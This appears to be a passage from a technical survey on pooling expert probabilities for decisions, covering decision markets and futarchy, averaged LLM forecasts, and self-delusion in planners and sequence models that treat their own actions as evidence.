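If models remain incompatible, Alrajeh and colleagues give each a probability that reflects the reliability of the experts behind it, and compare interventions by their chance of success and their cost. In the firm's case, Ines's and Paul's models each get a probability of 0.5. An intervention replaces whatever normally determines the firm's choice, so it gives no evidence about which model is right, and the probabilities stay at 0.5. Withdrawal then has a probability of 0.5 under both acts.

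#### Pooling the basic questions first

Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*, suggest a related method that does not need a causal graph. A group pools its members' probabilities only for certain basic events, the *premises*, and derives the rest. For rain and heat, the group would pool the probability of each and then estimate how strongly the two are correlated, perhaps by pooling the correlations in its members' opinions.

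For Ines and Paul, the premises are advertising and withdrawal, each with a pooled probability of 0.5. Both advisers' correlations are zero, so the pooled correlation is zero and the choice stays irrelevant. The method also works in the earlier example of Simpson's paradox, where both advisers thought advertising made withdrawal five percentage points less likely. Each adviser has a correlation of −0.05, and combining this with the pooled probabilities of 0.5 keeps the five-point difference.

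The group has to decide which events count as basic, and Dietrich and List say no purely formal test can settle this. They suggest treating an event as basic if ordinary language describes it with a simple sentence. "It will rain" would then be a premise, but "it will rain or snow" would not.

A group also has limited freedom in how it pools the premises. Suppose Ines and Paul were both certain that the companies would either both move or both do nothing. Each would then give the two moves the same probability, and a pool that kept their shared certainty would have to do so too. That would generally be impossible if Ines had more weight on one question and Paul on the other. Dietrich and List prove that a group that pools each premise on its own and keeps every shared certainty must use the same formula for two logically unconnected premises. With three or more premises, the formula must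 be a weighted arithmetic average unless each premise implies the next.

### Leaving the opinions unmerged

The firm can also keep both opinions as they are, work out the expected value of each act under each opinion, and reject an act only if the same alternative has a higher expected value under every opinion. Not advertising has an expected value of 9 under Ines's opinion, compared with 8 for advertising, and 1 under Paul's, compared with 0, so the firm rejects advertising.

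An unmerged set of the advisers' opinions preserves everything they agree about, because it contains only those opinions. Elkin and Pettigrew compare five ways of pooling on eight desirable properties, including independence preservation, and only the unmerged set has all eight.

Isaac Levi thought the set should also contain every weighted average of the opinions in it. He held that people who disagree shouldn't rule out any possible compromise until they learn more. Stewart and Ojea Quintana's *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities* defends such a set as a consensus that doesn't prejudge the dispute.

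Including the averages between Ines's and Paul's opinions brings the dependence back, because every such average makes advertising a sign of withdrawal. With conditional expected values, advertising comes out ahead under any average that gives each adviser at least 2 per cent of the weight, so the firm can no longer reject it, although both advisers would. Unconditional expected values avoid this problem, as they do with any single linear pool.

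A more cautious rule also avoids the problem. The firm can find each act's lowest expected value under any opinion in the set, then choose the act whose lowest value is highest. Assuming that the firm performs a given act changes the weights within each average, but the probability of withdrawal still ranges from 0.1 to 0.9 across all the averages. Paul's opinion therefore gives the lowest conditional value for both acts, 0 for advertising and 1 for not advertising.

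Kyburg and Pittarelli have another objection to filling in the set, which applies even when acts are no evidence about states. Under a test that Levi favoured, an act is acceptable only if it is best under some opinion in the set. In their example, two sources choose among three acts. The first source values its favourite at about 4.38, and the second values its favourite at about 3.13. The third act is a compromise, which they value at 3.56 and 2.94 respectively. Neither source would choose it, so the test rejects it if the set contains only their opinions. But it is the best act under the equal-weight average, so filling in the set makes all three acts acceptable.

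Even without the averages, an unmerged set often leaves the choice open. Suppose the firm could lease a warehouse for 4, which would bring in another 10 if the rival withdrew. Ines values leasing at 14 and doing nothing at 9, while Paul values them at −2 and 1. The set still rules out advertising but doesn't determine whether the firm should lease or do nothing. Averaging the conditional probabilities favours leasing, which is then worth 6, while doing nothing is worth 5. The cautious rule favours doing nothing, because it uses the lower values, which are Paul's.

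Elkin and Pettigrew suggest that a group should buy a bet only at a price all its members would pay, and sell only at a price all would accept. This can leave the group undecided over a wide range of prices. The firm, for example, would pay at most 10 for a ticket that pays 100 if the rival withdraws, and would sell it for no less than 90. At any price in between, it would do nothing.

The set also has no weights, so a foolish or dishonest source counts as much as any other. An adviser who reported a probability of 0.01 or 0.99 without good reason could make the range so wide that it is almost useless. Elkin and Pettigrew find no satisfactory way to give such sources less influence.

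If the sources have different payoffs, the firm must keep each source's probabilities together with that source's payoffs. Jasper and Kamal, who wanted to see the film for opposite reasons, then both rank going above staying at home. Elkin and Pettigrew report that, for two such people, keeping each person's probabilities and payoffs together is the only way to respect every preference the two people share.

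### Voting on acts

The sources can vote on acts instead of pooling their probabilities. Each source votes for the act that is best on its own opinion. Ines and Paul both vote against advertising, so the firm doesn't advertise. An act that every source recommends always wins, whatever the sources think the agent will do and whether they follow evidential or causal decision theory. This holds even if the sources assign different payoffs.

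This last feature can be a weakness. The two gentlemen who each expect to win their duel would both vote to fight it.

With more than two acts, majority preferences can form a cycle, as they did with the experts' arrows. Suppose one adviser ranks three acts A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so every act loses to another. Voting for a single favourite can also miss a good compromise. In Kyburg and Pittarelli's example, the compromise act has the highest average value but would get no votes.

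A vote also ignores how much is at stake for each voter. If two advisers value an act 1 more than the alternative and a third values it 20 less, the act wins by two votes to one. Averaging the three advisers' values with equal weights would favour the alternative by 6.

Kyburg and Pittarelli discuss a rule of Savage's that takes such differences into account without merging any probabilities. A source's *loss* from an act is how far the act falls short of the best one in that source's opinion. The group chooses the act whose largest loss to any source is smallest. In the three-act example, the compromise gives the first source a loss of about 0.81 and the second a loss of about 0.19. Each of the other acts gives one of them a loss of at least 1, so the rule selects the compromise. In the firm's case, each adviser's loss is 1 from advertising and 0 from not advertising, so the rule selects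 not advertising. Kyburg and Pittarelli show that the rule never selects an act if another is at least as good for every source and better for at least one. However, it gives great influence to whichever source reports the largest loss.

The firm could instead ask each adviser for the expected value of each act and average the answers. If the advisers share the firm's payoffs, this gives the firm the missing information about intensity and is the same as the first method described, averaging their conditional probabilities with fixed weights.

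Finally, the group's votes on acts may conflict with its votes on reasons. In a case with the same structure as one in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, a majority of directors could agree that the rival is weak, and a different majority that advertising pays if the rival is weak, while most vote against advertising. A board that has to publish its reasons would need to settle those reasons first and derive the decision from them.

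### Choosing a method

Which pooling rule the firm should use depends on what it wants the result for and why its advisers disagree. Tammet and colleagues find that using a rule when the conditions that make it correct don't hold can greatly increase the cost of the resulting decisions.

| Purpose or situation | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| Choosing between acts when the advisers share the firm's payoffs and nothing links their errors about the firm and the rival | Average the conditional probabilities with fixed weights |
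| Building a model for many decisions, with experts in different fields who broadly agree about causes | Agree on a causal graph, then pool each variable given its causes |
| Estimating a few basic quantities when nobody has a full causal picture | Pool the premises and their correlations |
| Finding out which acts the firm can safely rule out | Keep the opinions unmerged, without the averages between them |
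| Choosing between two acts when advisers will recommend but won't give probabilities | Vote |
| Predicting the rival after the firm has acted, when exactly one adviser is right about both companies | Average the joint opinions and keep the dependence |

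## Forecasting groups and markets that are asked what a decision would lead to

Instead of choosing a pooling rule, the firm could let many people bet on what the rival will do. In a *prediction market*, people trade shares that pay 1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 0.7 suggests a probability of 70 per cent. The price combines the traders' opinions in a way that depends on their attitudes to risk. Even if nobody decided to average the opinions, the price can therefore be a linear pool, which can produce a reversal.

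### How a price pools opinions

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, consider traders who follow the *Kelly rule*. These traders stake whatever fraction of their wealth makes it grow fastest in the long run, which is the same as maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. If a share costs q and a trader gives the event a higher probability p, she stakes the fraction (p − q) ÷ (1 − q) of her wealth on it. Traders who think the event less likely than the price suggests bet against it by a matching rule. The bets on the two sides balance at the price

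q = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where wᵢ is trader i's share of all the traders' wealth. This is the linear pool, with wealth as the weights.

The proof assumes that no trader is large enough to move the price and that nobody changes their mind after seeing the price. So Ines and Paul should stand for two camps of many small traders, each camp with half the money. As in the main example, Ines's camp gives both advertising and withdrawal a probability of 0.9, and Paul's camp gives both a probability of 0.1.

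Betting also changes how much weight each camp's opinion gets. Suppose each camp has 50, and the market first takes bets on whether the firm will advertise. The price is 0.5, so Ines's camp stakes 40 on advertising and Paul's stakes 40 against it. If the firm advertises, Ines's camp has 90 and Paul's has 10. If a market then opens on whether the rival will withdraw, the price will be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, because the winnings have re-weighted the two camps just as conditioning on the act re-weights the sources in a linear pool. The price would be 0.66 if both camps had staked half as much, leaving Ines's with 70, and 0.5 if nobody had bet on the firm's choice.

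A good argument for letting winners gain influence is that it limits how much worse the market can forecast than its best trader. Suppose we penalise each forecast by the logarithm of 1 ÷ p, where p is the probability it gave to what actually happened. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that the market's total penalty exceeds the best trader's by at most the logarithm of 1 ÷ w, where w is that trader's initial share of the wealth. For a trader who starts with half the money, this limit is about 0.69, however many bets follow. But it applies to the total over all the bets, and doesn't show that someone who has won one bet about the firm knows more about the rival.

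Other attitudes to risk lead to other pools. Pennock and Wellman (2013), in *Representing Aggregate Belief through the Competitive Equilibrium of a Securities Market*, study traders with exponential utility, whose willingness to take a given gamble doesn't depend on their wealth. The price of a single event is then a logarithmic pool of the traders' probabilities, and a trader who is half as risk-averse as another has twice the weight. Critics of pooling had said that the weights lacked a definite meaning, but here they measure each trader's tolerance for risk, rather than expertise.

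Pennock and Wellman also prove that if a trader of this kind thinks two events are independent, the trader bets on each as if the other market did not exist. So winning a bet on the firm's choice would not lead Ines's camp to stake more on the rival, and the price of withdrawal would stay at 0.5.

### Two ways of betting on a decision

The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that organisations use markets to advise on decisions, an idea he later called *futarchy* when applied to government. In *Conditional Markets*, he illustrates it with four shares, one for each combination of whether troops move and whether there is war. Dividing the price of "troops move and war" by the price of "troops move" gives the probability of war if the troops move.

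The usual alternative is to refund bets. One market takes bets on withdrawal and returns everyone's money if the firm does not advertise. Another takes the same bets but returns the money if the firm does advertise. Bailey (2025), in *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets*, prefers the four shares because refunds tie up money. A trader who buys for €50 and sells for €75 can't take out the profit, since the market may later have to undo both trades.

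The two designs lead to different advice for the firm. With four shares, a Kelly trader spends on each share the fraction of her wealth that equals her probability for it. Ines's camp spends 81 per cent of its money on "advertise and withdraw", 9 per cent on each of the mixed combinations and 1 per cent on the combination with neither, and Paul's camp spends the same percentages in reverse order. The prices are 0.41, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.41, as in the linear pool. The implied price of withdrawal is therefore 0.82 if the firm advertises and 0.18 if it doesn't, although every trader thinks the choice is irrelevant to withdrawal.

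With refunds, the calculation goes as follows:

- Only one of the two markets will count, so a trader can use all her wealth in both.
- Her expected log wealth is P(advertise) times its expected value if the firm advertises, plus P(not advertise) times its expected value if it doesn't. A bet in the advertising market affects only the first of these terms.
- P(advertise) multiplies that whole term, so it makes no difference to which bet is best. She bets by the Kelly rule, using her probability of withdrawal given advertising.
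- The price is therefore the wealth-weighted average of the traders' conditional probabilities, which is 0.5 in both markets.

This is the method of averaging conditional probabilities with fixed weights, and it leads to a recommendation against advertising. But the result depends on two further assumptions about how the betting works.

One assumption is that the same money can back a bet in each market. Ines's camp wants to stake 80 per cent of its wealth in each. If the platform requires separate money for each bet, the camp can't afford this, so it puts more into the advertising market because it expects that market to count. Paul's camp puts more into the other market. The price then settles at about 0.64 in the advertising market and 0.36 in the other. Advertising is then worth 5.4 and not advertising 3.6, so the reversal returns.

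The other assumption is that traders cannot bet on the decision itself. If they can, Ines's camp arranges to have 90 of the 100 in the case where the firm advertises, and the prices return to 0.82 and 0.18. Bailey notes that a black market might offer such bets even if a platform forbids them.

| Design | Traders | Withdrawal if the firm advertises | Withdrawal if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four shares | Kelly rule | 0.82 | 0.18 |
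| Refunded bets, same money backs both | Kelly rule | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Refunded bets, separate money for each | Kelly rule | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Refunded bets, plus bets on the decision | Kelly rule | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Four shares | Exponential utility | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last row extends Pennock and Wellman's result, which covers one event or two mutually exclusive events. With a share for every atom, each trader's holding of a share rises with the logarithm of the ratio of her probability to the price, scaled by her risk tolerance. Traders' holdings of each share must sum to zero, so the prices form a logarithmic pool over the atoms. The market therefore has the same weakness as that pool, in that adding shares in a third matter on which traders disagree, such as the newspaper story, could make the firm's choice informative.

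An exchange might want to offer as few shares as possible. Pennock (2013), in *Compact Securities Markets for Pareto Optimal Reallocation of Risk*, shows that when some types of trader agree on Markov independences, a much smaller market can allocate risk as well as one with a share for every combination of outcomes. Traders with exponential utility who agree that the firm and the rival are independent need only one share in each. Kelly traders would still use shares in the other combinations, because they want to carry their winnings from one bet into the next.

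### Do the prices measure effects?

Most of the debate about decision markets concerns a different problem. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), the blogger Dynomight argued that refunded bets show how likely an outcome is if we learn that a decision was made, but a decision-maker needs to know what the decision would cause. The forum post *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made a similar point ten years earlier.

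In one of Dynomight's examples, a new chief executive would be slightly better for Tesla than Elon Musk, but there are rumours that the chair of the board hates Musk and wants to ruin him. If she fires him, the rumours are probably true, and she may then damage the company. Traders should therefore expect a lower share price if she fires Musk, even though firing him would help.

Dynomight argues that letting the market make the decision doesn't avoid this, and gives an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B has a 59 per cent chance of always landing heads and otherwise always lands tails. The organiser will flip whichever coin has the higher price and refund bets on the other. If traders expect to find out about coin B before the market closes, they should bid almost 1 for it. They win if it always lands heads, and if it always lands tails, its price will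 fall, coin A will be flipped and they'll get their money back. Coin B therefore has the higher price even though it is less likely to land heads.

Dynomight also proves that no change to the payouts can solve this as long as the market refunds bets when the price is below some threshold. Two people may agree about everything that happens when bets stand and disagree only about what would happen in the cases where bets are refunded. They then disagree about how good the act is, but no payout gives them a reason to bet differently from each other.

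In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that the price of coin B is biased, but says this happens only when new information arrives after traders set the price and before someone decides. He recommends announcing the moment of decision, using only prices from just before it, and letting people with inside knowledge trade. If the moment is uncertain, the organiser can open a new market before each possible decision and include waiting as an option. Bailey's experiment with the coin market supports both sides. Traders bid coin B far above coin A at first, but after the organiser revealed coin B's type, the closing prices reflected the coins' real chances.

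A reader of Dynomight's post offered a more limited defence, arguing that overbidding for an unlikely option makes sense only while the bet will probably be cancelled. Once the option looks likely to be chosen, anyone who thinks it is bad should sell. On this view, the prices of options with little chance of being chosen are unreliable, but the market may still choose the best option.

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that giving the market control doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a market is used to decide whether to build a bronze bull, a wasteful monument to prosperity. If traders believe that markets approve such monuments only when the economy is strong, they will treat approval as a sign of a strong economy. The price conditional on approval will then be higher than the price conditional on rejection, so the bull will be built. A trader who priced only the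 statue's effect would lose money. The argument shows that the belief would sustain itself if traders held it, but not that they would come to hold it.

The post's main real-world evidence comes from Ford's internal markets on possible car features, where traders were too optimistic about low-priced features. They may have thought that any feature Ford chose to test must have some merit. However, Ford may also have cancelled bets on features it never showed to customers, and the post calls the evidence circumstantial.

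### Selection by an informed decision-maker

In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson attributes the difference between conditional and causal estimates to decisions based on information that market prices don't reflect. In the case of Musk and the coins, each trader has reason to treat the choice as informative. This differs from the pooling effect, where no trader thinks the choice is informative, but it becomes informative in the pooled forecast because the traders disagree.

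For comparison, suppose that all traders expect the firm to know how strong demand is and so, like the earlier adviser, think advertising would be a sign of weak demand. Like her, they put the probability of withdrawal at 0.68 if the firm advertises and 0.32 if it doesn't. Refunds don't help, because traders bet according to these conditional probabilities.

| Withdrawal if the firm advertises / if it does not | Four shares | Refunded bets, same money backs both |
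|---|---|---|
| Two camps disagree, and neither thinks the choice informative | 0.82 / 0.18 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| All agree that the firm knows more than they do | 0.68 / 0.32 | 0.68 / 0.32 |
| Either case, if a fair coin makes the decision | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 |

Hanson's remedies address selection directly. If the firm's directors trade and so reveal that demand is weak, everyone puts the probability of withdrawal at 0.8 under either act, which is the adviser's figure for weak demand. The remedies reduce the pooling effect only if they also bring the two camps to agree about what the firm will do. Letting the market decide may do this, because traders who watch the same prices can all see which act is ahead. But the re-weighting depends on the ratio of the probabilities the two camps give to an act, so the price for an act that everyone thinks unlikely could still be badly wrong.

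### Deciding at random

A coin toss removes both problems, because it gives traders no information about demand and both camps agree on its chances. There is also a theoretical case for randomness. Chen and colleagues proved in 2011 that when a market's prices determine the decision, traders have a strict incentive to be honest only if every option has some chance of being chosen, as *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) explains. Always choosing the option with the best price does not reliably reward truthful forecasts, according to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021).

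The theorem assumes that traders can see one another's forecasts. The creditworthiness paper avoids the need for randomness by having people report simultaneously, so nobody knows what the others' reports will lead the organiser to do.

However, choosing at random means the organiser must sometimes pick an option with a worse market forecast, and *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that making this rare creates another problem. If an option has a 1 per cent chance of being chosen, the reward for a forecast about it must be multiplied by a hundred when it is chosen, so rewards vary widely and the organiser's worst-case loss is large.

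Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5 per cent of the proposals that a market would otherwise accept. He expects this to correct the estimates for rejection but says that those for acceptance may remain biased. With four shares and the two camps, random rejection barely corrects either estimate. The price of withdrawal stays at 0.82 if the firm advertises and rises only from 0.18 to 0.21 if it doesn't.

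Deciding by coin toss in 5 per cent of cases hardly does better, because it shrinks the gap between the two prices by only 5 per cent, from 0.64 to 0.61. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* derives the same proportional reduction for the bronze bull. If advertising costs 1, the gap would have to fall below 0.1 to prevent the reversal, so the firm would have to toss a coin in about 84 per cent of cases.

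Letting bets stand only when the coin decides works much better. In another of Hanson's suggestions, the organiser rolls two dice and, if both show one, tosses a coin to make the decision. Traders bet on what will happen in that case. Both camps give each act the same chance once both dice show one, so the price of withdrawal is 0.5 under either act, however rarely the dice land that way.

The main objection to this scheme is that it can be manipulated. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* gives the example of a company that wants a government contract. A coin flip settles the decision 1 per cent of the time, and in the remaining cases officials follow the market 80 per cent of the time. The company could profitably risk about 160 times the value of the contract to keep its price high, because it would rarely have to pay for its bad bets. Honest traders would just as rarely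 profit from correcting the price. If many of these markets ran at once and the same money could back bets in all of them, honest trading would be more worthwhile, but manipulation would also be cheaper.

### Averaged forecasts

Many forecasting groups have no market and combine their members' probabilities by averaging. The members are now often language models. Groups usually average either the probabilities themselves or their log-odds, the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). For a single yes-or-no question, the first method is the linear pool and the second is the logarithmic pool.

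Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models for the probability of statements taken from a prediction market, without letting them search the internet. The main comparison used 94 questions whose answers became known after all the models' training data ended. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is coded as 1 if the statement turned out true and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent gives 0.25.

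| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Average of the probabilities | 0.313 |
| Median | 0.343 |
| Average of the log-odds | Worse than the median |
| Logistic regression trained on 160 earlier questions | 0.241 |

Simple averaging did worse than answering 50 per cent every time, and the method that learned to weight the models did only slightly better. Averaging log-odds gives confident forecasts more influence, which probably hurt accuracy because the models were often confident and wrong.

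Other studies find smaller differences or a stronger benefit from averaging:

- Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, tested 70 model configurations in 16 groups, with more than 1,000 shared questions in each. They learned the weights on separate data. In 11 groups, a linear pool of two weaker models matched or beat the strongest model, and in all 16 some pair came within 5 per cent of its Brier score. An average group offered about 70 pairs, so this doesn't mean that a typical pair would do so well.
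- *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) compares ways of combining repeated runs of a forecasting system and finds that averaging log-odds does not consistently beat averaging probabilities. Averaging probabilities can never give a worse Brier score than the runs have on average, because squared error is a convex function of the forecast. The same proof does not work for log-odds.
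- *AIA Forecaster* (2025) finds that averaging ten forecasts is far better than using one, and that the median, or an average without the highest and lowest forecasts, performs about as well.

These scores don't show which average is safe for choosing between acts. Peng and colleagues include questions about combinations, such as whether it will rain in both of two cities or only in the first, and pool the answers to each one separately. If the firm did this for the four combinations that Ines and Paul judged, averaging their probabilities with equal weights would give the linear pool, which falsely links advertising and withdrawal.

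Averaging the log-odds would not even give a coherent opinion, because the probabilities of the four combinations would add up to only 0.52. Advertising with withdrawal would get about 0.17, neither would get 0.17, and the two mixed combinations would get 0.09 each. A group that pools each question separately therefore can't rely on the logarithmic pool to keep the choice irrelevant. It would do better to ask how likely withdrawal is under each act, because either kind of average then gives 0.5 for both acts.

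*ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) does test conditional questions, but only for individual models, and none of these studies compares ways of pooling the answers. It runs a simulated world with and without an intervention, so the true outcome is known in both cases. In one pilot, telling Claude Opus 4.5 about an intervention made its forecasts much less accurate, while a condition that changed nothing had almost no effect on accuracy. The same paired runs could show whether a pooled forecast exaggerates a decision's effects.

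## AI systems that act on several models at once

Suppose the firm replaces Ines and Paul with two computer models that give the same probabilities as in the main example, and lets a program decide whether to advertise. Whether the program rejects the action that comes out best under both models depends mainly on whether its own acts change the weight it gives each model.

### Planners that compare possible actions

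In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards how to act. Some of these systems use a *world model*, which predicts what will happen next given the current situation and a possible action. The system tries many actions in the model and carries out the one with the best predicted result. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026) describes a world model that predicts the results of many candidate action sequences and treats each sequence as an intervention.

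A planner with several world models can average their predictions for each action, using weights fixed in advance. This is the earlier method of averaging conditional probabilities, so the forecast of withdrawal is 0.5 under both acts and the program doesn't advertise. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) points out that reinforcement learning normally treats actions this way. An action selects which set of probabilities to use and has no probability of its own.

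With fixed weights, however, the planner is safe only for a single step. Suppose the rival decides afresh each month whether to compete, and a campaign that costs 1 would bring in 10 if the rival competes in the first month and stays away in the second. The rival's chance of staying away each month is 90 per cent in Ines's model and 10 per cent in Paul's. That sequence has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 in her model and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 in his, so the campaign's expected return is 0.9 under both, which is less than it costs. But a planner that averages the models at each step with equal weights uses a probability of 0.5 for each month. It calculates a probability of 0.25 for the sequence and an expected return of 2.5, so it runs the campaign.

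The planner has in effect combined Paul's first month with Ines's second. It can avoid this by valuing the whole plan in each model and averaging the values, or by re-weighting the models within the plan by how well they predicted each imagined result. With re-weighting, if the rival competes in the first month, Ines's weight falls to 0.1, and the chance that the rival stays away in the second month is 0.18. Multiplying this by the 0.5 chance that the rival competes in the first month gives 0.09, the same as in both models.

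Averaging also can't correct a mistake that all the models share. *Do-JEPA* (2026) explains that a world model learns from records of what happened next, whereas a planner has to predict what would happen if it acted differently. If a hidden cause affected both the recorded behaviour and the results, the model can attribute the results to the wrong variable, and its prediction error will not reveal this. Both of the firm's models might then treat advertising as driving rivals out, when weak demand caused both the advertising and the rivals' exit.

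### Systems that predict their own actions

Other systems learn a single probability distribution over whole histories that include both their own actions and what they observe. The most familiar example is a pretrained language model. The text it continues can include its own earlier replies and a user's messages, and it predicts both in the same way.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, set out two ways for a system to update its weights on several hypotheses. In both formulas, the probabilities are the hypothesis's own, and the system rescales the results so that the weights sum to one:

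- *Observations only*: old weight × P(observation | act)
- *Acts and observations*: old weight × P(act) × P(observation | act)

The table applies them to a program that starts with equal weights and then advertises.

| | Ines's weight after the act | Forecast of withdrawal | Her weight if the rival then withdraws | Her weight if the rival then stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
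| Acts and observations | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.5 |

In the second row, Ines's model gains weight because the program did what that model predicted. If the rival then stays, the model's wrong forecast cancels the gain, and the program returns to equal weights instead of favouring Paul's model.

The effect can reinforce itself if the program chooses its acts by sampling from its own predictions. At first it is 50 per cent likely to advertise. After advertising once, it is 82 per cent likely to advertise again, and a second advertisement raises Ines's weight to about 0.99. Even if the program never finds out what the rival does, it will end up putting almost all its weight on one model, and each model is equally likely to be that one. This happens because acts sampled from the average have the same probabilities as acts sampled from a single model picked by a coin toss.

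### Self-delusion in sequence models

Ortega and colleagues called this problem *self-delusion*. In their simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so a model trained on the expert's behaviour learns that whoever opens a box finds the prize. A system that imitates the expert without this knowledge picks a box at random. If it then treats its choice as evidence, it becomes certain that it picked the right box, although the chance is one half. The choice is irrelevant to the prize's location under each hypothesis about where the prize is, but it becomes conclusive evidence when the system averages the hypotheses.

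Another of their examples shows why experience may not correct the delusion. Of five slot machines, the best pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert chooses the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. Suppose an imitator tries the third machine and wins nothing:

- The choice multiplies the odds that the third machine is best by 0.6 ÷ 0.1 = 6.
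- The failure multiplies them by 0.25 ÷ 0.75 = 1/3.
- Together they double the odds, so the probability rises from 20 per cent to about 33 per cent.

An imitator that ignored its own choice would lower the probability to about 8 per cent. In one of the published runs, the deluded imitator settled on the third machine almost at once and kept playing it, though it won only 5 of 20 rounds. It settled on a wrong machine in two of its three runs, whereas the corrected version was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three of its runs. These six runs illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

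Treating past actions as interventions fixes this by removing P(act) from the formula, which leaves the rule that uses only observations. This requires knowing what causes what. For example, if opening a box determined where the prize was, the choice of box would be good evidence of the prize's location.

A system can also learn to treat its actions this way. Ortega and colleagues let the system act during training while an expert who knows the hidden fact says what they would have done at each point, and training adjusts the probability the system gave to the expert's choice. Records of past behaviour are not enough, because they do not show what the expert would have done after the system chose differently. The delusion matters little if the system's observations soon reveal the hidden fact.

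### Findings since 2021

Later work on imitation supports this diagnosis. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that sequence models can eventually recover the behaviour of a better-informed expert if they train on situations produced by their own actions. Methods that learn only from existing records can "latch" onto misleading features. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) says that learning to treat actions as interventions solves the problem, but that methods for doing so have needed to interact with a demonstrator or a simulator.

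Experiments have also measured how language models respond to their own output. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to keep a running total as more words arrived. They then replaced the models' earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at the hundredth turn. Larger models were no less affected, but models that reason at length before answering were unaffected. The difficulty of each step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) finds that a written counter still works where the running total fails, and notes that the counter only requires adding one at each step.

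In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then let them change their answer. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5 per cent of the time when the experimenters hid its first answer, and 13.1 per cent when they showed it. The same model had given that first answer to the same question, so seeing it should not have made the model much more confident.

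In both experiments, models seem to treat their own output as evidence. For example, a language model that sees errors in a transcript may infer that the transcript's author makes errors. But neither experiment shows which hypotheses a model is weighing, so neither isolates the pooling effect. Kumaran and colleagues also found that models gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them, which self-delusion does not explain.

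### Agents that average over all computable worlds

AIXI is an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. Roughly, it averages over every environment that a computer program could generate, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the acts with the highest expected reward. It updates its weights on observations only, so its own acts don't change them.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study joint AIXI, a version of AIXI that averages over programs generating the agent's acts as well as its observations. They show that the acts "control the weights", which makes joint AIXI a kind of evidential decision maker. If the initial weights treat agent and environment as independent, joint AIXI's forecasts are essentially the same as AIXI's.

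The joint average can also provably fail to learn a simple environment in which each observation copies the act before it. The failure requires a special sequence of acts that no program could compute, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would produce one. The joint average learns every deterministic computable environment if its probabilities are rescaled to sum to one at each step.

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, had already worked out how evidential and causal agents behave over many steps. They assume a single given model with a hidden state, but the same rules apply if the hidden state is which of several models is right. Both agents treat their past acts as evidence about the hidden state, but only the evidential agent treats its next act as evidence too, as in a single decision. So a causal program that had advertised,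 for any reason, would give Ines a weight of 0.9 afterwards. The remedy proposed by Ortega and colleagues prevents this by treating past acts as interventions.

An evidential agent can also treat its whole plan as evidence, rather than only its next act. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. The agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and may later meet a kitten. An agent that conditions on its whole plan intends not to pet the kitten, takes this as evidence that it doesn't have the parasite, and skips the doctor, while an agent that conditions only on its next act goes to the doctor. Similarly, a program that conditioned on its whole plan could raise its forecast of withdrawal just by planning to advertise next year.

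They also show that a causal agent's behaviour depends on what its model counts as a hidden state. Any model with several hidden states can be turned into one with a single hidden state and the same probabilities for acts and observations. This conversion doesn't affect evidential agents, but it makes the causal agent behave like the evidential agent that conditions on its next act.

This could matter if a developer trained one network to reproduce the average of Ines's and Paul's histories. The network would give withdrawal a probability of 0.82 after advertising and 0.18 otherwise, but it would contain no record of the two models. A causal planner that used it would treat the difference as an effect of advertising and pay up to 6.4 to advertise.

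### When the dependence is wanted

Meulemans and colleagues regard the link between an agent's actions and its surroundings as an advantage. Their agents are unsure which *universe* they live in, which includes both the agent's own way of choosing and everything around it. An agent's actions are then evidence about other agents that work in a similar way.

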